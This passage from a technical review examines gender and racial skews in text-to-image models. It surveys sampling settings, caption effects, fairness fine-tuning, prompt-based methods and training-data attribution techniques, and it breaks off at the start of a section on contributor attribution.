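Friedrich and colleagues also tried to improve Stable Diffusion 3.5. Adding gender and race terms at random, regardless of the prompt, lowered precision. They then used a language model, Llama 3, to identify which attributes each prompt left open, taking a majority vote over several answers. Adding the chosen attributes to the prompt gave the best precision and recall of all the methods and beat Firefly on both. Using the same attributes to steer the image generation process came second. Nizam and Davis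 also use prompts to move the output towards a declared target, but DivBench tests whether a product avoids applying such a target when it shouldn't.

### Several images for one request

Thinking mode in ChatGPT Images 2.0 can produce several images from one prompt. If a product plans the images together, it can vary the people across them or keep the people the same. The images are then not independent samples, so the natural unit of measurement is the request.

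Suppose that an auditor makes $m$ requests and gets $n$ images for each. If women make up a share $p$ of the output, the variance of the observed share is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{mn}\,\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big]$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the genders of two people from the same request. Take 100 requests with four images each, and a true share of one half. If the images are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. If all four pictures show the same person, $\rho$ is 1 and the margin is about 10, as though the auditor had only 100 images. If the product always returns two men and two women, $\rho$ is $-1/3$ and the share doesn't vary at all.

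All three products have the same overall share of women, so an audit should also report the average gender mix within a request. An audit can't measure that mix if it collects only one image per request, as Balestri's did.

OpenAI's older measure would also need a new definition. A product that put exactly one woman in every set of four would score 100% for heterogeneous outputs, although three quarters of the people would still be men. More variety within a request isn't always better, because someone who wants a four-panel story about a doctor needs the same doctor in every panel.

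Thinking mode can also search the web before generating an image. The search results may change from day to day, so the output distribution for a prompt could change even if OpenAI doesn't change the model or its settings.

### What outsiders cannot see

Outside auditors can measure the mix of people in a product's images for the prompts they choose, but not in its total output, because only the company has logs of how often users type each prompt.

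Auditors also can't separate the stages of the chain. Suppose one product uses a balanced model and doesn't reword prompts, while another uses a model that draws only men unless the prompt asks for a woman, and adds that request half the time. Both would give the same results for "a doctor", though their results might differ for a longer prompt that the rewording rule doesn't cover. An auditor can find hints of such a rule by varying the wording or comparing an API with an app, but needs the reworded prompts to confirm it.

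When a filter blocks a picture, the user sees that the request failed but not what the picture showed. Without records of the blocked pictures, outsiders cannot check whether the filters block pictures of women or dark-skinned people more often than pictures of others.

Personalisation makes the problem harder. OpenAI says users can change ChatGPT's default behaviour through personalisation, and it hopes eventually to adapt images to each user's location. If it does, auditors in Bologna and Nairobi will get a different mix of people from the same prompt. Both audits could be accurate, but neither would show what users elsewhere see.

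## Experiments that shift the distribution

Researchers who have a model's weights can change one part of the system, keep the rest fixed, and count the people again, which outside auditors of ChatGPT or Gemini can't do. If the demographic mix changes, it depends on that part.

### The same weights with different sampling settings

In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) changed only the sampler, the procedure that turns noise into an image, in models that were already trained. Some models generated handwritten digits in the style of Biased MNIST, where each digit usually has its own background colour. Another generated faces in the style of BFFHQ, where 95% of the people labelled "young" are women and 95% of those labelled "old" are men (the paper lists 99.5% for some experiments). They also gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". They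 measured how often each model generated the majority combination, such as a zero on red, an old man or a male lawyer.

One setting they changed was the strength of guidance, $w$. At every step the network estimates how to make the noisy image $x$ more probable, once with the prompt $y$ and once without it ($\varnothing$). The sampler then exaggerates the difference between the two estimates:

$$\tilde s(x; y) = s(x; y) + w\,\big[s(x; y) - s(x; \varnothing)\big]$$

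As a simplified example, suppose that images differ only in gender, and that men are 60% of people in the training data but 80% of the lawyers. If the rule applied exactly, a guidance strength of 1 would raise the share of men among generated lawyers to 91%, and a strength of 2 would raise it to 97%. If men were also 60% of the lawyers in the training data, guidance would not change their share. Real guidance follows this arithmetic only roughly.

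The results for digits and faces mostly matched this prediction. The output was less skewed than the training data with weak guidance and few steps, and more skewed with strong guidance. But strong guidance doesn't always favour the majority. In the ten-digit version of Biased MNIST, most nines had a grey background, and grey is close to the average of all the colours. Strong guidance pushes images away from the average, so the grey nines disappeared.

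Roos and colleagues varied the number of sampling steps in Stable Diffusion between 6 and 250, keeping the weights and the prompt the same. As the number of steps increased, the share of men among the generated lawyers rose from 94.9% to 98.7%. Women became about four times rarer, and the entropy fell from 0.20 to 0.07 nats. Each setting had more than 600 usable images, so chance can't explain the difference. Very short runs produce worse pictures, which the vision-language model might have mislabelled, but the share of men kept rising after a score for image quality had levelled off.

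It is less clear why more steps should mean fewer women. Roos and colleagues suggest that a sampler with few steps makes numerical errors early, which push some images off their usual path and towards rarer results. Adding fresh noise during sampling made the majority colour more common on the digits, although they had expected it to produce rarer images. Their explanation is that most paths lead to the majority result, so an image that jumps to another path usually lands on one of those. The noise had little effect if the sampler added it before the background colour had begun to form or after it had settled.

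These explanations don't fit all the results equally well. On the digits, the number of steps mattered only when the sampler added fresh noise, but the Stable Diffusion figures come from a sampler that adds none. Whichever explanation is right, a statement such as "Stable Diffusion 2.1 draws women as 5% of lawyers" is incomplete without the settings used to generate the images, and two careful audits of the same model can disagree because their software has different defaults. Roos and colleagues argue that a very large number of steps comes closest to the distribution the model has learned. An audit of what users see should use the settings that users have.

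### The bias amplification paradox

If a model learns to imitate its training data, its output should be about as skewed as the data. Several studies had found it more skewed. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked why. They compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 with the models' training images from LAION for 62 occupations. For each occupation they made 500 images with each of four prompts and calculated

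$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ is the percentage in training images whose captions mention the occupation. A positive $A$ means that the model has amplified the skew.

At first the model seemed to amplify the gender imbalance in its training images by 12.57 percentage points on average. For example, women were 25% of the engineers in the training images but 10% of those in the generated ones. But about 60% of the training captions stated the person's gender, whereas none of the prompts did. Captions also stated gender more often when it was unusual for the job. They did so for 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones.

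Suppose that 20 of 100 mechanics in the training images are women. If we remove every image whose caption states a gender, about 6 women and 56 men remain, and the share of women falls from 20% to 10%. The prompt "a mechanic" doesn't state a gender either, so it resembles the remaining captions. Among engineers whose captions didn't state a gender, women made up 10%, the same share as in the generated images.

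Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with texts that matched more closely. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
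| Training captions without gender words used as prompts | 2.05 |

The figure of 0.68 understates the model's amplification. When a caption states a gender, the model draws that gender 98% of the time, so those captions leave almost no room for amplification. The 2.05 in the last row is a fairer estimate. The result also varies with the wording of the prompt. With both restrictions, amplification was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" a worker but 8.72 points, about half its initial value, for "A portrait photo of" one. The average also leaves out occupations in which the majority switched from one gender to the other.

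So most, but not all, of the apparent amplification came from comparing captions with prompts that were worded differently. This implies that balancing a generator's training data may not balance its output. A dataset could contain as many female engineers as male ones, and a model could still learn to draw men for "an engineer" if the captions call the women "female engineers" and the men just "engineers". Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people type.

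### Skews in LAION and skews in the output

Sixty-two occupations are a small part of what a model learns. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labels almost 200 million people in an earlier LAION collection. Classifiers labelled about 42% of them as men, 35% as women and the rest as unclear or mixed. More than half had no clear racial label. Among those who did, White people were the largest group, about four times as common as Black people, the second largest.

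They then took a long list of words for people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated the share of women in training images whose captions contained it, and the share of women in up to 100 usable images that Stable Diffusion generated for "A picture of a …". The correlation between the two shares was 0.80. A linear fit to the training shares explained 64% of the variation between words for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4.

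Girrbach and colleagues summarise this, together with similar results for CLIP, by writing that the data predict 60% to 70% of gender bias. This is easy to misread, because the percentage describes how well the training data predict *which* words lead to more women, not how many women the model draws overall. If Stable Diffusion drew ten points fewer women for every word, the fitted line would move down and the percentage would stay the same. The measure therefore cannot detect a general tendency to draw men, like the one in Gupta and Brown's audit, or uniform amplification.

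The comparison also assumes that the two collections have similar skews, because both versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of LAION-5B, which is later and larger. The results for race were inconclusive because too few words appeared often enough with people who weren't white. Still, the annotations show racial skews in the data. In images whose captions contained crime words, the share of Black people was 51% above their usual share, and the share of Middle Eastern people was 206% above theirs. This fits the dark-skinned people that Stable Diffusion generated for "a person stealing", but nobody has measured how much the skew in the data contributes to the skew in the generated images.

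Neither of these studies changed any training data, so they can't rule out that something else, such as the network that encodes the prompt, produces part of the pattern. Kuchlous and colleagues' small model gives a reason to take that possibility seriously, because it generated mostly female nurses after training on balanced images. In *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, researchers at the company Runway did change the data. They continued training Stable Diffusion on synthetic images made from prompts that combined many ethnicities, genders, ages and professions. The resulting models generated more women and more people with dark skin. Runway reports that its fairness measure improved by 97.7% for gender and 150% for skin tone. The experiment shows that new data can shift the output, but not that the old data caused the original skew.

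### Correcting a batch of images

Developers can also keep the data and change the objective, the quantity that training tries to minimise. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, designed an objective called the distributional alignment loss, which moves the output towards any chosen group shares. For an even split between men and women, each round of training works like this:

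1. Generate a batch of images for one prompt. For gender, Shen and colleagues used 24.
2. Run a classifier on each face to get the probability that it looks like a man or a woman.
3. Draw 24 target labels at random from the desired distribution, as if tossing a coin 24 times.
4. Match the labels to the images so that the images need to change as little as possible in total. The "man" labels go to the faces that already look most like men.
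5. Average over all possible sets of coin tosses. This gives, for each image, the probability that its target is "man" or "woman".
6. If one target has a probability of at least 80%, adjust the model so that the image moves towards it. Otherwise leave the image's gender alone.

Two further terms in the objective keep each image similar to the one the original model generates from the same noise, and keep the faces realistic.

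Suppose that 20 of the 24 faces look like men and 4 look like women, and we rank them from most to least masculine. The chance that 24 coin tosses give at least 10 "man" labels is 85%, and the chance of at least 11 is 73%. The ten most masculine faces therefore get the target "man", and by symmetry the ten least masculine get "woman". The middle four get no target. Four of the ten faces with the target "woman" already look like women, so training changes the other six.

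None of those six pictures has anything wrong with it. Each picture's target depends on the other 23 images in the batch, so if one of the six were the only man, its target would be "man" and training would favor keeping it as it is. In a batch of one, each target has a probability of 50%, which is below the threshold, so the loss is zero whatever the picture shows. Onoda and colleagues' reward for covering several groups likewise gave no signal for single images.

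Shen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. The average difference between the shares of men and women fell from 0.67 (a split of about 84 to 16) to 0.23 (about 62 to 38). With 60 images per prompt, a perfectly balanced generator would still score about 0.10 by chance. Another method, which removes gender from the model's encoding of the prompt, raised the difference to 0.98. Removing an association from the encoding evidently doesn't make a generator draw both groups, and it can leave the generator with a single default.

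Only the attributes named in the target improved. Training for gender left the racial imbalance almost unchanged (0.42 before and 0.44 after), and training for race made the gender gap slightly larger. Training for both together reduced the share of people whom the classifier judged old from 20.2% to 14.7%. When Shen and colleagues added a target of 25% old people, the share rose to 24.8%. The original 20.2% was already close to that target, but it was an average across prompts, and for some, such as "senator", the model drew only old people.

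The training can also meet its target with faces that the classifier assigns to one gender and people would assign to the other. This sometimes happened when Shen and colleagues changed the part of the model that draws the image, and they recommend changing the part that processes the text instead.

Training only five artificial words at the start of the prompt reduced the gender gap to 0.24. So the original model could already draw women in these jobs, and a small change to its input was enough to make it do so. But changing one part of a system can alter the mix of people even if the skew began elsewhere. The five words might be compensating for skew in the pictures, the captions or the text encoder, and the result would look the same in each case.

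Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro (2024), in *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training*, connect the objective with the data. Ordinary training brings the model's distribution $p$ as close as possible to the data distribution $q$. They add the condition that $p$ must also stay within a set distance of the distribution $q^i$ of each underrepresented group, and prove that the best solution is a mixture:

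$$p^\star = \frac{q + \sum_i \lambda_i q^i}{1 + \sum_i \lambda_i}$$

A stricter condition for a group gives it a larger weight $\lambda_i$. In CelebA's celebrity photographs, 42% of the people are men. Adding the distribution of men with a weight of 0.16 would produce an even split, since $(0.42 + 0.16)/1.16 = 0.5$. With an ideal model, the new objective therefore has the same effect as giving some training images more weight.

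### Asking for diversity

The easiest intervention is to change the prompt. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* compared neutral prompts for five occupations with prompts that explicitly asked for diversity, using five models. The demographic mix changed substantially, often from one extreme to the other. The share of women among Imagen 4's software engineers rose from 0% to 90%, and Grok-2's chief executives went from all men to all women. SDXL Turbo drew only white nurses with the neutral prompt and only Black nurses with the diversity prompt, so its racial entropy was zero both times.

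With only ten images per condition, smaller changes may be due to chance, but changes from none to all are too large for that. A likely reason is that the model handles each request separately. In a single portrait, the closest it can come to following the instruction is to draw someone other than its usual person. If it does that every time, the new set is uniform too.

Nizam and Davis avoid this problem by having a program outside the model control the distribution. The user declares a target, and the program divides the planned images among prompts that name a group, such as "a doctor with dark skin". With a target of one third each for light, medium and dark skin, 60 images would mean 20 per prompt. They measured the error as the sum of the squared differences between the actual and target shares. For 30 occupations, the error fell from 0.129 to 0.030 with their main model, a version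 of Stable Diffusion, and it also fell with three other models.

Two other prompt-based methods made the skew worse, with errors of 0.378 and 0.335. One of them, EntiGen, gave dark skin to 93% of the people in low-status jobs. Nizam and Davis suggest that words for dark skin affect the model much more than words for light skin because captions rarely mention light skin. Seshadri and colleagues found the same pattern with gender, which captions tend to mention when it is unusual.

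The success of target-based prompting is partly built in, since the prompts name each group. The experiment tests whether the model draws the group named, and the error of 0.030 indicates that it mostly does. However, the errors evidently pool ten occupations, so opposite skews in single occupations could cancel out. The method also needs control over the whole set of images. If users request one picture at a time, the program has to choose the group at random or keep a record of what it has already drawn.

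Naming a group in a prompt may change more than the person in the picture. Nizam and Davis didn't test whether their added words also altered clothes or settings. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) had tested this for gender by changing only the word "person" to "woman" or "man" and keeping the same seed. Objects that the prompt didn't mention appeared at different rates for women and men. The pictures for "person" were also slightly but consistently more similar to those for "man" than to those for "woman". A program that inserts gender words could therefore balance the number of men and women but still give them different surroundings.

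### Prompts outside the test

Shen and colleagues trained their model on one template, "a photo of the face of a …, a person". Joint training for gender and race cut the racial imbalance from 0.42 to 0.09 when the template was filled with new occupations, but only from 0.39 to 0.30 on 40 freely worded prompts about occupations, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." After training, the gender imbalance was 0.32 on those prompts, compared with 0.16 on the template.

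*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2025) searches for prompts on which such models fail. A language model writes natural-sounding prompts that don't mention gender. As it writes, classifiers use the image model's internal signals to estimate how often each unfinished prompt would produce an image of a man. The search keeps the wordings that score highest on both naturalness and skew. The table gives the average share of men for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and for a version fine-tuned with Shen and colleagues' method.

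| Prompts | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Curated by people | 53% | 49% |
| Written by a language model, no search | 69% | 59% |
| Found by a mild search for men | 76% | 64% |
| Found by a strong search for men | 91% | 76% |

On the curated prompts, the fine-tuned model looks almost perfectly balanced. The 76% comes from a deliberate search for bad cases, so it doesn't describe ordinary use. The second row is closer to ordinary use, and there the fine-tuned model still drew 59% men. Fine-tuning helped in every row, so its effect carried over to new prompts, but it didn't fully balance them. A strong search for prompts that produce women reached 66% women with the original model but only 42% with the fine-tuned one. The remaining skew was mostly towards men.

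The wordings that shifted the output were often innocuous. Adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. Words such as "computer" and "saxophone" were associated with men, and "garden" and "cozy" with women. A list of occupations in a fixed template contains none of these words, so neither training nor testing on it would reveal their effect.

Some newer papers report better results on unfamiliar prompts. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) presents a method that improved every fairness measure when the researchers switched to a different prompt template. This is a milder test than using freely worded prompts, because each prompt still consists of a profession in a short standard sentence. *FairFlow* (2026) extends this kind of work to the newer models FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion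 3, but concentrates on prompts already known to produce skewed images. It finds that improving fairness tends to reduce image fidelity somewhat.

Plitsis and colleagues propose adding the prompts they find to the training set. That would probably correct the model's output for those prompts, but finding out whether it had corrected anything else would require a new search on the corrected model.

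## How per-image attribution works and why it misses diversity

Researchers could measure how a set of training photographs affects the people in a model's images by removing the photographs, retraining the model and counting the people again. For a large model, doing this for every set is too expensive. Attribution methods estimate the effect of removing training images without retraining. Most methods for diffusion models estimate the effect on one generated image at a time. This suits questions about copyright and payment, such as which artists' paintings contributed to a particular picture.

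### Comparing gradients

Suppose that a model with weights $\theta$ has drawn a picture of a doctor, $\hat x$. Retraining it without training image $x_i$ would give slightly different weights, $\theta_{-i}$. The influence of $x_i$ on the picture is the resulting change in some measurement $f$:

$$f(\hat x;\theta_{-i}) - f(\hat x;\theta)$$

Attribution methods usually measure the training loss, the network's average squared error when it estimates the noise added to the picture. If training without $x_i$ would raise this loss, the network would be worse at restoring the picture, so $x_i$ presumably helped to produce it.

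An influence function estimates this change from the trained model alone:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss on the generated picture, $g_{\hat x}$. It has one number for each weight in the network, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases.
2. Calculate the gradient $g_i$ of the loss on each training image.
3. Calculate $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the whole training set. Its inverse corrects for the fact that some weights shift more easily than others when one image disappears.
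4. Combine the three and rank the training images by the result:

$$\mathcal I_i = g_{\hat x}^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

Suppose a network has only two weights and we ignore $H$. If the generated picture has the gradient (3, 1), a training image with the gradient (2, 1) scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, and one with (−1, 2) scores −1. Training moves the weights against an image's gradient, so learning from the first image also lowers the loss on the generated picture, while learning from the second raises it slightly.

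Real networks are too big for this. A small image model with 35.7 million weights has an $H$ with more than a quadrillion entries. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, multiplies every gradient by a random matrix. This makes the gradients much shorter but roughly preserves the products between them. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, kept 32,768 numbers per image. In the version for diffusion models, the score is

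$$\phi(\hat x)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(x_i)$$

where $\phi$ is an image's shortened gradient and $\Phi$ stacks those of all the training images.

Two variants followed in the same year. Journey-TRAK attributes the intermediate images between the initial noise and the finished picture. D-TRAK, from *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023), replaces the loss with other quantities, such as the squared size of the network's noise estimate. Its designers had no theoretical reason to expect this to work better, but it did.

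Lin, Tao and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose that a model trained on cats and dogs draws a cat. If its developers remove all the cats and retrain it, the same starting noise will lead to a dog. The picture has changed completely, yet the loss may hardly differ, because it reflects how well the network removes noise and not what the picture shows. Their Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS) therefore compares the noise estimates of the two models directly:

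$$\mathbb E\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(\hat x_t,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_{-i}}(\hat x_t,t)\big\|^2$$

To check the idea, researchers removed 1,000 random training images and regenerated 60 pictures from the same noise. The change in the pictures correlated at 0.485 with the change in noise estimates and at only 0.257 with the change in loss.

This is a better measure of how much a picture would change. But a squared distance can't be negative, so the score doesn't show the direction of the change. A training image that makes the doctor look more like a woman and one that makes the doctor look more like a man could get the same score.

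### From hours to milliseconds

A slower approach adjusts the model to forget the generated picture, then checks which training images the model has become worse at restoring. With about 100,000 training images, this takes more than two hours per picture.

In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) turned attribution into an image search. They generated 5,000 images, found the 10,000 most similar training images for each, and ranked those with a slower attribution method. They then trained an embedding in which the similarity between a generated image and a training image predicts that rank. A search takes 19 milliseconds, while generating the image takes 21.5 seconds.

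Other recent methods are also fast or need less access to the model. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, trained a small network to imitate the rankings of a gradient method, and this network also takes milliseconds. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, compare small patches of the generated and training images without using the model.

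Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues acknowledge that their search ranks the training images by their effect but doesn't preserve the size of each effect. It also treats images unlike the generated picture as unimportant, because training assigned the worst rank to random images from outside the 10,000. That makes sense for copyright, but photographs of women help determine how often a generator draws men, and a search that starts from a picture of a man may rank those photographs low.

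### How researchers test the scores

For most generated pictures, nobody knows which training images were responsible. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem with "attribution by customization". They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a new image, or a few images in one style, and generated pictures of the new object or in the new style. The added images must have influenced these pictures, so a good attribution method should rank the added images above random ones from the original training set. The researchers built more than 18,000 such models and generated over four million pictures.

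The answers are only partly known, because the original training data also influenced the pictures. Doing well on this test doesn't guarantee doing well on others. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues found that an embedding tuned on the customization data was no better than the untuned version at finding images whose removal damages a picture.

That removal test is more direct. For each of 110 generated pictures and each method, the researchers removed the 4,000 training images that the method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much the loss on the picture rose.

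The linear datamodeling score (LDS) also covers the rest of the ranking. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data, often half of it. For each subset, they add up the attribution scores of its images to predict the retrained model's loss on the generated picture. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, so 100% is perfect and 0% is no better than chance.

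The LDS figures below come from Lin, Tao and colleagues, who used one model trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10) and another trained on paintings in five styles (ArtBench-5). The last two columns come from Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, who used a different model. Removing random images raised the loss by 3.47 thousandths.

| Method | LDS, photographs | LDS, paintings | Rise in loss (thousandths) | Time per picture |
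|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 1.7% | 6.6% | 6.44 | 10 ms |
| Journey-TRAK | 7.3% | 13.3% | 5.72 | 3.6 min |
| TRAK | 10.3% | 19.5% | 7.05 | 3.8 min |
| D-TRAK | 16.1% | 23.9% | 9.59 | 47 s |
| DAS | 23.7% | 32.8% | – | – |
| Unlearning | – | – | 10.70 | 2.3 h |
| Fast Data Attribution | – | – | 9.35 | 19 ms |

The better methods clearly find images that matter to a picture, since removing the images they select does almost three times as much damage as removing random ones. They are much weaker at predicting how the loss varies between subsets, with even DAS reaching a correlation of only 0.24 to 0.33.

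Neither test has much to do with the mix of people. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, found that with enough training images, the probability of a generated picture stayed nearly constant whichever random half they removed. But a random half of a large dataset contains almost the same proportion of women as the whole, so this result doesn't show that the probability would stay the same if they removed only women.

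### The same photographs, opposite effects

Suppose that a generator learns to draw doctors from 720 photographs of men and 180 of women, and reproduces these proportions exactly. Its output is 80% men and 20% women. If we remove 100 of the photographs of women, 80 of the remaining 800 photographs show women, and the output becomes 90% men and 10% women. The table compares this with a generator that learned from 720 photographs of women and 180 of men and loses the same 100 photographs.

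| Original photographs | Women before | Women after | Entropy before (nats) | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 720 men, 180 women | 20% | 10% | 0.500 | 0.325 |
| 180 men, 720 women | 80% | 77.5% | 0.500 | 0.533 |

The photographs contribute to diversity when women are in the minority and reduce it when women are in the majority.

Either generator could have drawn a given picture of a female doctor. In both cases, a good attribution method would correctly give high scores to photographs of similar women, because the model learned to draw such pictures from them. But we can't work out the group shares from one picture, so even if a method perfectly predicted how retraining would change this picture, we wouldn't know whether the photographs raise or lower the generator's diversity.

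For two groups, the missing information is a single number. If $p$ is the share of women, a small change $\Delta p$ changes the entropy by about

$$\Delta H \approx \ln\!\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)\Delta p$$

The logarithm is 1.39 when women make up 20% of the output, 0 when they make up half, and −1.39 when they make up 80%. Seshadri and colleagues showed in their work on captions that real generators don't exactly copy the proportions in their training data, so the size of $\Delta p$ would differ from this example. The sign of the logarithm would still depend on the rest of the output.

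Some newer methods attribute each feature of a picture separately. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, point out that for a watercolour of a dog, one training image may have contributed the dog and another the style. They trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, and attributed the shape and colour of red triangles separately. The top-ranked training image had the right shape or colour 91% of the time. A similar method might separate the photographs that made a doctor look like a woman from those that supplied the white coat. This would help find the relevant photographs, but it wouldn't show whether adding more of them would make the output more diverse.

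### Adding up the scores of a group

Questions about diversity usually concern groups of images, such as all the photographs from one agency. Scoring each image and adding up the scores can give the wrong total for a group, even if every score is right.

In the generator that starts with 80% men, removing one photograph of a woman lowers the entropy by 0.00124 nats. Multiplying by 100 gives a predicted fall of 0.124 nats for removing 100 such photographs, but the actual fall is 0.175. The prediction is almost 30% too small because each removal makes women rarer, so the next removal lowers the entropy by more.

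The sum can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the output shows 495 women and 405 men, so women make up 55% of it. Removing one woman brings the output closer to an even split and raises the entropy, so adding up 300 such effects predicts a rise. But removing 300 women leaves 195 women among 600 photographs, or 32.5%, and the entropy falls from 0.688 to 0.631.

In these examples, photographs interact only through the shares. In a neural network, they also interact through what the model learns from them jointly. If two photographs are nearly identical, removing either may have no effect because the other remains, while removing both could change the output a good deal. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) cites Koh and colleagues (2019) as showing that adding up individual influence estimates often fails to capture such interactions. Lin, Lu and colleagues cite the same work as a reason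 to value all of a contributor's images together.

Murata and colleagues avoid the addition by making the model forget a whole group at once, for example every painting in one style. They then compare how well the original and altered models fit a generated picture. On CIFAR-10, this was about 100 times faster than retraining without each group.

The method still scores one generated picture at a time, but it also produces an approximation of the model trained without the group. This approximation is more useful than the scores for measuring diversity, because anyone who has it can generate a few hundred pictures, count the people in them and compare the counts with those from the original model.

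### Aiming the gradient at the group shares

Gradients themselves are not the problem. The influence formula works for any smooth measurement of the model, as Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues make clear, and the loss on one picture is only the usual choice. To attribute diversity, we could replace it with an estimate of the share of women. We would generate pictures from $N$ fixed starting noises $z_j$, have a classifier give the probability $c$ that each shows a woman, and take the average:

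$$\hat p(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c\big(G_\theta(z_j)\big)$$

Here $G_\theta(z_j)$ is the picture that the model makes from noise $z_j$. The classifier has to give probabilities because a plain label jumps from "man" to "woman" and has no useful gradient. The estimated effect of removing training image $i$ on the entropy is then proportional to

$$\ln\!\left(\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}\right)\nabla\hat p^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

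This has the same form as a per-image influence score, except that the gradient comes from many images and the logarithm gives the correct sign. Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning also passes gradients through a classifier, which shows that this approach is practical.

Researchers have attributed properties of the whole output to training images in an older type of image generator, the generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network generates images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. Only the second network receives the training images directly. *Influence Estimation for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Terashita, Ohashi and colleagues, 2021) traced how removing a training image would affect the second network and, through it, the first. It then estimated the effect on measures of the whole output, including the Inception Score. Removing the images it identified as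 harmful improved several of these measures. *Data Cleansing for GANs* (Terashita, Ohashi and Hara, 2025) added a version that needs less memory and proved limits on the estimation error.

The Inception Score is closely related to demographic entropy. Its logarithm is the entropy of the classes in the output minus the classifier's average uncertainty about each picture. If the classifier sorted people by gender and was always certain, this logarithm would equal the entropy of the gender shares. Attributing demographic diversity in a GAN would therefore mainly require a different classifier.

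### Could we average the per-image scores?

Another option is to score many generated pictures separately and combine the results. This can work if each score estimates the effect on the logarithm of the picture's probability, $\ln P_\theta(x)$. The gradient of the share of women is

$$\nabla p = \mathbb E\big[c(x)\,\nabla\ln P_\theta(x)\big]$$

where the average covers the generator's own output, and $c(x)$ is now 1 for a picture of a woman and 0 for a picture of a man. We would therefore keep the scores for pictures of women, set the others to zero, and average over all the pictures.

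The labels are essential because without them the scores average to zero for every training image, which hides any effect on the demographic mix. The average is zero because a model can't make all of its own pictures more probable at once. For example, when women make up 20% of the output, a small fall in their share lowers the log-probability of each picture of a woman by four times as much as it raises that of each picture of a man. There are four times as many pictures of men, so the effects cancel.

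Diffusion models also make these log-probabilities hard to calculate, so researchers use substitutes such as the loss. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues found that influence functions too often predicted that removing training images would lower the loss on a generated image, when removal mostly raised it. A sign error may not matter to someone looking for the most influential images, but it would make an image that adds to diversity appear to reduce it, or the reverse.

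### Recent work on whole distributions

*Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (Scarvelis and Solomon, 2025) derives a formula for how a diffusion model's denoising would change if its developers gave slightly more or less weight to a set of training images. It uses the formula to estimate how each generated picture would change. These estimates correlated with the actual changes after retraining and fine-tuning. Applying the method to many starting noises and classifying the predicted pictures might show how the new weights would affect each demographic group's share of the output, though the formula is strictly accurate only for small changes in the data.

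*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) studies the distribution of results across repeated training runs, not across the images from one model. Two runs on the same data can produce different models because training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. This is relevant to diversity because, if removing some photographs changes the share of women in the images by one percentage point, a second run on the original data might have changed it just as much.

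Other researchers have calculated how each output affects a property of the whole. *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) rewards each generated image for its effect on FID, which compares whole sets of images, so the same image can earn a different reward when the other images change. *SetPO* (2026) derives a similar formula for the diversity of language models' answers. An answer's score is the sum of two terms, one for its own novelty and one for its effect on the novelty of the other answers. Both methods score outputs, so tracing diversity to training images would require a further step.

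Nobody appears to have combined these pieces to attribute gender or race in a text-to-image model. The results would depend heavily on the classifier. Shen and colleagues found that following a classifier's gradient can produce faces that the classifier and people label differently. The training images with the highest scores might then be the ones that best confuse the classifier, so people would have to check a sample of the pictures the retrained model generates.

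## Tracing diversity to training data by retraining

To measure how one photo agency's pictures affect a generator's diversity, one can retrain the generator without them and count the people in its output again. This requires no per-image scores. Contributor attribution builds on this idea by giving each contributor, such as an agency, an artist or a photographed celebrity, one score for the effect of all its training images on a global property such as diversity.

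The difficulty is choosing which models to compare, because a contributor's effect depends on who else contributed.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose agency M supplies photographs of men, and agencies W1 and W2 each supply photographs of women. A model is worth 1 if it can produce images of both men and women, and 0 otherwise.

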